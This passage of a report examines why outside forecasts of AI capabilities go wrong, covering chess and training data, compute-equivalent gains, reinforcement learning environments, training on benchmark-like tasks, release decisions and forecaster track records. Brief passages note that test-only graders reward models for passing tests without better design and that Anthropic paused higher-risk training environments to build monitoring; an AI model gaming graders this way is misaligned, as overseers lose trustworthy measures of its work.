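Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. A player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten times as many points in a match. The blog post *Debunking the Chessboard* tested the completion model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, and estimated its rating at around 1750, the level of a good club player. OpenAI's chat models did far worse. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* put the chat version at roughly 1000, and only when the user phrased the request well. At those ratings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would take about 99% of the points in a match between the two. It was also much more reliable at chess than GPT-4, a larger and generally more capable model, so a forecaster who ranked the models by size or general ability would have got the order wrong.

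The best evidence for an explanation appeared three months later, in the appendix to OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The paper studied whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one, and used chess puzzles as one of its tests. It disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, and that OpenAI had kept only games between players rated 1800 or higher. The paper does not mention gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, but it notes that the models in its chess experiments, which came in a range of sizes, had all been pretrained on chess games. OpenAI therefore probably used similar data for its other models of the period.

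The main rival explanation is the chat format. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, summarised experiments by the blogger dynomight, who got GPT-4o, a later chat model, to play chess almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most helpful tricks were giving the model three examples of a position with a valid reply and having it repeat all the previous moves before choosing its own. GPT-4o evidently had much of the skill already, but an ordinary conversation didn't bring it out.

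The format explains why OpenAI's chat models did worse than a related OpenAI model, but not why other companies' models at the time played chess badly in every format. Willison attributes that difference to OpenAI's chess data. Both explanations could be true, because the data could have given the models the skill while the format determined whether users saw it.

Readers of dynomight's blog proposed other explanations. One suspected that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess program. *Debunking the Chessboard* found that the model made an illegal move in 16% of its games, which is hard to reconcile with the use of a chess program. Another reader suggested that OpenAI had added chess examples after pretraining, because an employee had been experimenting with them. That is harder to rule out, but training data would still be the cause.

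Chess has since become a convenient setting for controlled experiments on training data. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) compares three versions of a 25-million-parameter model that differ mainly in the chess positions they learned from. One version used 13 million puzzle positions, and another used fewer than 55,000 positions from games between chess programs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the puzzle version also trained on 20 times as much text in total.

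### Converting better data into compute

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an improvement that came from something else. It provides a common unit for effects that are otherwise hard to compare, such as a 3-point gain in chess puzzles, a 5-point gain in mathematics and the effect of buying more chips. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare a model trained with compute $C$ with an improved version that used the same compute. They then estimate $C'$, the compute that the ordinary kind of model would need to match the improved one, and calculate the gain as $C'/C$.

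Often nobody has trained an ordinary model large enough to match the improved one, so the method gives only a minimum estimate of the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute as Toolformer, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than about 20.

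A scaling law makes the calculation explicit. Suppose a model's loss on some fixed collection of text is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $E$ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and $a\,C^{-\alpha}$ is the reducible part. Now suppose that better data lower $a$ by 10% and leave $E$ and $\alpha$ unchanged. To match this with the old data, the company would need compute $C'$ such that

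$$a\,C'^{-\alpha} = 0.9\,a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{C'}{C} = \left(\frac{1}{0.9}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

The gain is about 8.2 if $\alpha$ is 0.05 but only about 2.0 if $\alpha$ is 0.15, because additional compute reduces the loss more slowly when $\alpha$ is small. Each doubling of compute lowers the reducible loss by 3.4% when $\alpha$ is 0.05, so it takes about three doublings to match the better data. When $\alpha$ is 0.15, one doubling lowers it by 9.9%, which is almost enough. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

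| Reduction in $a$ from better data | Gain at $\alpha = 0.05$ | Gain at $\alpha = 0.10$ | Gain at $\alpha = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 8.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 87 | 9.3 | 4.4 |

How much better data improve a model depends heavily on how steeply loss falls as compute increases, and outsiders have to guess that slope. A claim that new data were "worth eight times the compute" may describe a small improvement in loss if the curve is flat, or a large one if it is steep.

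Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add data quality to the scaling law as a separate number. They varied quality by corrupting training text to different degrees. Moderate corruption did fairly little harm, and cleaner text substantially reduced the size of model, and hence the compute, needed to reach a given loss. But a single number for quality works best when datasets differ only in how clean they are. It can't describe the difference between FineWeb-Edu and C4, each of which produced the better model on some tasks.

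Compute-equivalent gains also often hold only for particular skills. In one case that Davidson and colleagues examined, researchers trained an existing model further on carefully cleaned scientific and mathematical text, using about 10% of the original compute. The gain was about 5 on science and engineering benchmarks but more than 67 on mathematics benchmarks. Extra pretraining compute tends to improve many skills at once, so a model with a gain of 67 in mathematics is not equivalent overall to one trained with 67 times the compute. Davidson and colleagues also have little confidence in any individual estimate, because they relied on other teams' published results, which did not always allow a clean comparison.

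Gains can also change with scale. The worked example assumed that better data do not change $\alpha$. Suppose instead that $\alpha$ is 0.15 with the old data and 0.14 with the new, and that the new data give a gain of 2.0 in a company's small trial runs. If the company then increases its compute a thousandfold, the gain will shrink to about 1.3. Good data can also run out, because a filter that keeps only the best 1% of web pages may leave enough for a small model but too little for a large one. Some improvements persist or even grow at larger scales, but a forecaster should not assume this from small experiments alone.

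### Why results alone can't separate data from compute

Suppose an outsider finds that a company's new model has a reducible loss 10% below its predecessor's, and that $\alpha$ is 0.05. The company may have used the same compute with better data, 8.2 times the compute with the old data, or a combination, such as a 5% improvement from data with about three times the compute. The outsider cannot tell which from the loss alone, because all three give the same loss. Outsiders usually know even less than this and have to work from benchmark scores, because closed companies rarely publish the loss.

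The cause of an improvement affects what a forecaster should expect next. If the improvement came from compute, the forecaster can look at the company's new data centres and estimate whether it can make a similar jump again. If it came from cleaning up the training data, the next jump depends on how much more there is to clean, and the forecaster can learn little about that from new data centres. A forecaster who credits compute with a gain that came from data will overestimate how much the next batch of chips will improve the company's systems.

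With data on enough models, researchers can statistically separate some of the causes of performance. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, came from its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. For the best models, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. This is the strongest evidence that a forecaster can predict much of a model's performance without knowing its training data. However, the percentage partly reflects how fast compute grew, since the top model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much as the top model at the start.

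Compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and compute, date and company together left 47% unexplained. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile of this unexplained variation used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between companies. By the study's formula, a 41-fold gain in efficiency would raise a score from 50% to 78%. The difference was 186-fold on a set of difficult mathematics problems, possibly because some developers had deliberately trained for mathematics.

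Differences of this size will matter little beside a 5,000-fold increase in compute over several years, but they could easily decide how capable a new model is after a single release cycle, in which compute might grow threefold. Mertens and colleagues can't say how much of the spread comes from data, because fine-tuning, specialisation and measurement error also contribute to it. They also left out reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering.

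Their figures for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, illustrate the difficulty. The study compares it with Llama 2 70B, the top model at the start of the period, which scored 30.2%. Adding the estimated effects of more compute, general progress in the field and the change of company to that score gives a predicted score of about 95% for GPT-4.5, but it scored 84.6%. OpenAI's data may have suited the test less well, or the company may have trained the model less efficiently in some other way. But OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's training compute either, so the researchers relied on a third party's estimate. If that estimate was too high, the real shortfall was smaller than these figures suggest.

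## How do hidden priorities and release decisions cause surprises?

Two companies could start with the same pretrained model and, after a few months of post-training, sell products that are good at quite different things. One might train its model mainly to repair software, and the other to work with spreadsheets. Each company also decides how large its next model should be, which version to sell and when to release it. Outsiders usually learn of these choices from the finished product, if at all, so a forecaster who correctly guesses the pretraining data and compute can still be badly wrong about what the product can do.

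### How reinforcement learning raises chosen skills

For an article in Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and at the start-ups that build reinforcement learning environments for them. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program with realistic figures in it. Each task pairs an instruction, such as to make a table of revenue by region, with a grader that scores the result, perhaps by comparing it with a correct table. One spreadsheet environment might support hundreds of tasks.

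The model attempts each task many times during training, and because its output is partly random, some attempts score higher than others. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), training makes an attempt more or less likely depending on how its score $r_i$ compares with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose that a success scores 1 and a failure 0, and that two of eight attempts succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets an $A$ of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the task.

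Companies therefore want tasks that their model can sometimes do. Several people Barber and Denain spoke to looked for a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. At a success rate of 0.02%, the chance is only 1.3%, and most of the computing time is wasted.

This threshold can make progress look sudden from outside. A skill may stay near zero for several releases, until better pretraining or practice on easier tasks lets the model succeed occasionally. Reinforcement learning can then improve the skill quickly. The published scores would show a flat line followed by a steep rise, and an outsider could not predict the rise from the flat part.

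Companies choose tasks for their commercial value and how easily a grader can score them. Programming and mathematics came first, but by the time of the interviews, demand was growing fast for office tasks such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. Mathematics tasks are easy to produce, but one founder said that what a model learns from them doesn't carry over as well to other skills, and another interviewee thought the market for them might be shrinking. If a company moved effort from mathematics to office work, its progress could slow on a mathematics benchmark and speed up on an office-work benchmark, even though its total effort stayed the same.

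The choice of grader matters even within a single field. Many repairs to a program will pass its tests, and some are much better designed than others. A grader that only runs the tests rewards all these repairs equally, so the model gets better at passing tests but may not get better at design.

Two models with similar overall scores can still perform differently in a particular field. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, received an overall capability score of 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 received 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. But Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and the two models' results in that field were far apart on some tests and almost equal on others.

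| Cybersecurity test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Attempts that produced a working attack on Firefox | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. A forecaster who assumed that equal overall scores meant equal skills would have overestimated Opus 5's result on the Firefox test by 36 percentage points. A forecaster who knew that Anthropic was not training Opus 5 for this work could instead have underestimated it. Opus 5 produced six times as many working Firefox attacks as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic thinks general improvement probably explains its skill. Knowing a company's priorities therefore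 helps only if the forecaster also knows how much training on other tasks improves the skill in question. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may also differ in size, so the choice of training tasks may not be the only cause of the gap.

Priorities can change while a model is still in training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused its higher-risk training environments for unreleased models for several weeks while it built a monitoring system. Most of this training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until staff have reviewed them. Forecasters outside the company could not have accounted for the pause before it happened.

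### What companies spend on environments

Public figures for this spending differ widely. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing, put Anthropic's actual spending at tens of millions of dollars a year and projected that it would grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even a fivefold rise from $50 million would reach only $250 million. Both figures may be right, because the first is a plan under discussion and the second is an estimate of contracts with coding and computer-use suppliers. An outsider can't tell from either one how much Anthropic spent in 2026.

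Prices for individual items are better known. According to Barber and Denain, a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, though a very complex one can cost $20,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good one of a complicated product like Slack can cost as much as $300,000. An exclusive contract costs four to five times as much as one that lets the supplier sell the same tasks to rivals.

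Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, a company in this business, estimates that each task uses about $2,400 of computing during training. At $1,000 per task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks, and training on them would cost another $2.4 billion. OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development was projected to reach about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. That total covers all its research and training, so we can't tell from it how much goes to reinforcement learning.

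A forecaster would gain more from knowing how the money is divided between skills. For $20 million, a company could buy 20,000 legal tasks at $1,000 each. That is about a tenth of one percent of OpenAI's projected computing bill, so it would not stand out in the accounts. Yet the collection would be large by the standards of published research. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a study of agents that work through a computer's command line, used 1,535 training tasks. Some companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential, according to Barber and Denain.

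### Training on material that resembles the test

A company can raise a model's benchmark score without training it on the test questions. If the benchmark consists of multiple-choice exam questions, the company can train the model on thousands of other exam questions in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt named this practice "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024) and distinguished it from contamination, in which the test questions themselves get into the training data. Training on the test task breaks no rule, but it makes scores hard to compare, because some models have had much more of this training than others.

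To correct for differences in how much practice models had already had, the researchers took open models of different ages and sizes and trained each one further on the same relevant examples before testing it. This extra training should help a model less if it has already had plenty of practice. Before it, newer models did better on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school maths problems than older models that had used the same pretraining compute. Afterwards, most of this advantage disappeared. A forecaster who had attributed the newer models' lead to better pretraining would have expected to see it on unrelated tests as well.

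Some abilities seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. The study also found that some of these jumps became more gradual when the models were first trained on the task. Smaller models had apparently been failing partly because they had too little training on that kind of question.

Training on thousands of software repairs probably does make a model better at repairing software, including programs that no benchmark contains. But the higher benchmark score isn't evidence that the model has improved equally at everything else.

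The ECI's formula shows how large that mistake could be. Suppose practice raises a model's score on one benchmark from 50% to 65% without affecting its other skills. On ARC-AGI, which has a steep slope, this rise implies about 3 more points of general capability. On WeirdML, which has a flatter slope, it implies about 8 points, which would normally correspond to about one and a half doublings of the time horizon. The index combines 41 benchmarks, which reduces the effect of an error in any one of them but not of an error that many of them share.

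Shared errors of this kind are plausible because suppliers now build training tasks that closely resemble benchmarks. Barber and Denain give the example of environments where a model must fix a code repository so that its tests pass, the same format as SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. The company Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks.

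Checks for contamination don't measure how much practice on similar tasks raises a benchmark score. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with a similar meaning. Such a comparison can show whether a model has practised on the exact questions or close paraphrases, but not how much of a good score on Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks included, comes from practice on other command-line tasks. For the leading commercial models, outsiders usually lack even the information such a comparison provides, as the Transparency Index found.

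### How size, timing and release choices break a trend

Trend lines for AI capabilities usually run through public releases. A company chooses which models to sell, at what size and when, so the line can bend even when the company's research is progressing steadily.

A new class of larger models can cause a surprise. When Anthropic introduced Mythos as a class above Opus, extrapolating from past Opus models no longer gave a good prediction of the company's best model. By the scaling law described earlier, with plentiful data and an $\alpha_N$ of 0.08, a model with five times as many parameters has a loss about 12% lower. This improvement comes all at once, and the company can't repeat it in the next model without another fivefold increase in size. A forecaster who mistakes it for a faster rate of progress will set later forecasts too high.

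The amount of computation a model uses for each answer also affects its score. Many models have settings that let them reason longer before answering, and a developer can choose which setting's result to report. For its capability index, Anthropic uses each model's best-scoring setting. External testers found that Claude Mythos Preview was still improving on cybersecurity tasks when it reached their token limit, so a higher limit would presumably have led to a higher score.

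The software around a model can matter as much as the model. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model rewrites a piece of code to run faster on an AI chip. Claude Opus 4.6 made the code 190 times faster with the standard software and 427 times faster with an experimental version. Mythos Preview, the next model to advance Anthropic's frontier, made it 399 times faster with the standard software. On this test, changing the software raised the old model's speed-up more than switching to the new model did. An outsider who saw only the standard results would have credited the whole difference to the new model.

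A company may also release several versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and can pass risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 did this in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench attempts and scored slightly lower than Mythos 5 as a result. A forecast of "Anthropic's best score" could therefore be right for only one version.

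Outsiders may never see some of the strongest models. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic was using a model heavily for coding and generating data but did not plan to release it. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi. The score fell from one released model to the next, while Anthropic's best internal score rose.

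Safety concerns or government orders can delay access to a model. OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported. On 12 June 2026, days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended access to both following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. By late July, Anthropic was again describing Fable 5 as its most capable generally available model. So the answer to a question about the best public model on 30 June would have depended on a government order unrelated to how the model was trained.

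### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

Claude Mythos Preview combined several of these problems. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6, and offered it only to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. An early version had been in use inside the company since 24 February, according to the online notes *Claude Mythos Preview*. Anthropic had called the technology too dangerous for the general public, but on 28 May it said it would soon release models of similar ability to all customers, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026).

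Anthropic measured the jump with its own version of the ECI, which combines scores for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for a change in the rate of progress, the company fitted one straight line to its leading models before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the dividing date set at each of its three previous leading models, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3.

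In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an outside analyst set out the rates behind these ratios.

| Where the trend breaks | Earlier rate (points per year) | Later rate (points per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier rates are almost the same, so the disagreement is entirely about the later line. With the break at Opus 4.6, that line covers only two months, so its slope depends heavily on the announcement date. A rate of 67.4 points per year is about 11 points over the 61 days between the two announcements. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the rate would have been about 45 points per year and the ratio 2.9. The analyst read a gain of roughly 8 points from the chart, which is about six months of progress at the earlier rate.

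The score was also uncertain. Most benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few helped measure its ability. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could have made the jump look larger or smaller. The analyst had read Mythos Preview's score off the April chart as about 161, but when Anthropic recalculated the index in June, the highest score for any version of the model was 158.91.

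Some outsiders doubted that there had been a jump at all. Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Mythos Preview roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contained more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's contained more difficult mathematics. If so, a model that had improved mostly at programming would look ahead of trend on Anthropic's index but not on Epoch AI's. Even though both worked from Anthropic's index, Todd expected Mythos Preview to have a time horizon of about 40 hours, while the analyst arrived at 87.

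### What explains the jump?

The table gives the scores that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview and its successors, with the 95% confidence interval for each.

| Model | Date (2026) | Anthropic's capability index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 158.91 | 156.19–162.84 |
| Mythos 5 | June | 161.29 | 157.32–165.39 |
| Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | 158.0–167.3 |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 161.98 | 158.20–169.00 |

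Anyone who had treated the jump as a new rate of progress would have predicted far too high a score for September. Starting from 158.91, five months of progress gives 187 at 67.4 points per year, 171 at 28.8, and 165 at the old rate of 15.5. Mythos 5.1 scored 162, so the old rate came closest and was the only one within the model's confidence interval. But the released models were not all Anthropic had. Model 2 already existed by then, and the company described it as a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks.

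If Mythos Preview jumped ahead because it was larger, the smaller Opus models should have stayed on the old trend, and later Mythos models should have improved at the old rate from a higher starting point. At first, both happened. Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.8 were on the old trend. Mythos 5 gained 2.4 points in two months, or about 14 points per year. Anthropic concluded that the old trend had continued, "simply shifted up" by the earlier jump.

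Outsiders had little direct evidence about size. The analyst could find no reliable estimates of the training compute of recent models and relied partly on leaked information about a new class, then called Capybara, that was larger than Opus. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, speculated from Anthropic's total supply of computing power that Mythos Preview was trained with around 10²⁷ FLOP. That is roughly in line with the long-term industry trend, so it would explain an unusual jump only if Anthropic had previously been below that trend.

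Todd took the price of Mythos, about five times that of the previous model, as a sign that it was about five times as large. Price became harder to interpret in June, when Anthropic charged only twice as much for Fable 5 as for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 might have been smaller than Mythos Preview, or Anthropic might have found a cheaper way to run it or accepted a lower profit. *Behold Mythos!* listed its parameter count as undisclosed.

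Opus 5's performance is hard to explain by size alone. In July it became the first Opus model above the old trend, level with Mythos 5. Anthropic may have made Opus larger, or whatever else had improved Mythos may have reached the smaller class by then. Training data could have carried the improvement over, because Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and Model 2 to generate data internally. If Opus 5 learned from such data, a smaller model would have gained the benefit of a larger one three months later, and a forecaster who treated the two classes as separate trends would not have predicted this gain.

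If AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, that would be the explanation with the largest consequences, because faster research would produce better models, which would speed up research further, and progress should keep accelerating. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not helped them significantly. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but this help came too late to have contributed to building Mythos Preview itself. Anthropic also calculated that doubling its overall rate of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, because experiments still need computing power.

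That last estimate is open to dispute. The analyst pointed out that, by Greenblatt's calculation, a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which is close to double. Greenblatt also thought the true gain was nearer 1.6-fold, which Todd thought would speed up progress by only about 1.2 times. Todd thought both figures were too low to explain the jump, and that chance or an unusually large increase in training compute was more plausible.

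The later scores are evidence against rapid compounding, since Mythos 5 was no further above the trend than Mythos Preview had been. They don't rule out a smaller effect of AI on research. METR's November assessment found a considerably faster pace than before and attributed most of the increase to AI's help.

The analyst suggested that Anthropic may also have tuned its models to the internal benchmarks that make up most of its index. The on-trend estimate for the public index is not independent evidence of such tuning, though it may look like it. The estimate was converted from Anthropic's own scores, as Todd notes, so any inflation from tuning would have carried over. Only tests that Anthropic did not control can settle the question.

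Cybersecurity has the most tests of this kind, and their results are mixed. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into an attack, and found a major advance. *How good is Mythos?* judged some results compatible with Mythos Preview being either exactly on trend or several months ahead. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step test, a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in at least one of ten attempts. The improvement in cybersecurity was therefore real, but it isn't enough to confirm a jump in general capability.

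Outsiders know least about the role of data. Anthropic credits the jump to specific advances by its researchers and calls the details too sensitive to publish. The advances could have been a better mix of pretraining text, new reinforcement learning environments or a more efficient training method. Each would lead to a different forecast, since a better training method might improve every later model, while new environments might mainly improve the skills they cover. Anthropic gave some external reviewers more detail, but everyone else had to predict the next model without knowing what had improved this one.

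## How accurate have outside forecasts been?

Between 2022 and 2026, most outside forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. They came close on several benchmarks for 2025 but badly underestimated progress in 2026, especially in mathematics. Few forecasters blame these errors on secrecy, and they more often say that they misread publicly available data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* evaluates predictions that 169 people made in 2022 about AI and other subjects. Some forecasters were experts in those subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. They forecast scores on three AI benchmarks and the year in which AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average,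 the superforecasters gave a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability.

The same forecasters expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Across all 38 questions that now have answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

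### The 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI a year later. Of the 421 people who answered, about three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the median forecasts with the results. OpenAI announced a much stronger model, o3, while the survey was open, so two of the benchmarks have a second starting score.

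| Benchmark | Task | Score at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
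| FrontierMath | Very hard maths problems | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. They were 13 points too low on OSWorld and 20 points too low on Cybench.

Only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, so Epoch AI could only guess at why the Cybench forecasts were wrong. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were and didn't extend the trend of past scores. Many also thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that was good at these tasks might be good at real cyberattacks and would bring its developer more scrutiny. Companies were more willing to report high scores than these respondents expected, which is a different error from misjudging what the models could do.

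Doubts about honest reporting may also have affected a question about OpenAI's own risk ratings. Respondents gave a 30% chance that the company would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI thinks these doubts explain a small part of the error. The larger part came from underestimating how much a model could help a non-expert make such a weapon. Another question, about AI's power to persuade people, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025.

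Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Epoch AI considered this underestimate the most striking result. Part of the error came from out-of-date information. The survey form gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $22 billion, which closes roughly 40% of the gap. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose 4.8-fold in a year.

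Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, averaging 81%. On revenue, only 58% did. As a group, people who had never seen the companies' training data were therefore about as uncertain as they should have been on the benchmarks. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because fewer than half of the respondents gave a usable range, and five benchmarks in a single year are few tests.

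### What the experts expected of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed experts regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the panel, known as LEAP. Its 339 experts include much-cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes.

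Todd, who had doubted the size of the Mythos Preview jump, joined the panel in August 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked his own and other people's forecasts against the results so far. The table compares his forecasts with the panel's medians. The 80% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time.

| Question | Median expert | Todd | Result |
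|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | 75% by end of 2030 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 14% by end of 2026 | 23% by end of 2026 | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Chance that AI solves, or greatly helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | 7% | Solved in September 2026 |

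Todd's FrontierMath forecast proved too low almost immediately. The best score had reached about 40% by the end of 2025, a year before his deadline, and was 94% in September 2026, close to the 97% he had expected for 2030. Yet he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. The respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted the end-of-2025 score almost exactly, many months in advance. Neither they nor Todd had seen the companies' training data, so secrecy alone can't explain why their forecasts were so much better than his.

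The experts made their LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts between 20 November and 20 December 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, which was the median expert's forecast for the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may account for the difference. The error also looks smaller when counted in problems. A reader commented on the Institute's post that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, while the experts' median of 14% amounts to about two.

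An unreleased result can quickly overtake a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the state-of-the-art time horizon in December of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was therefore already using a model that nearly matched the panellists' December forecasts when they made them.

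Almost everyone underestimated how soon AI would solve major open problems in mathematics. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. Todd notes that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

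Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that experts underestimated it less. The gap between experts and superforecasters seems to have narrowed since 2022. In the spring 2026 survey, the two groups gave nearly the same forecast for the end of the year, but superforecasters expected faster progress on longer tasks. Their median date for an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts.

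Todd's formal forecasts had a mixed record. Three were within the range he had given, or on course to be, and the two clear misses were both much too low.

### A time horizon that doubled within weeks

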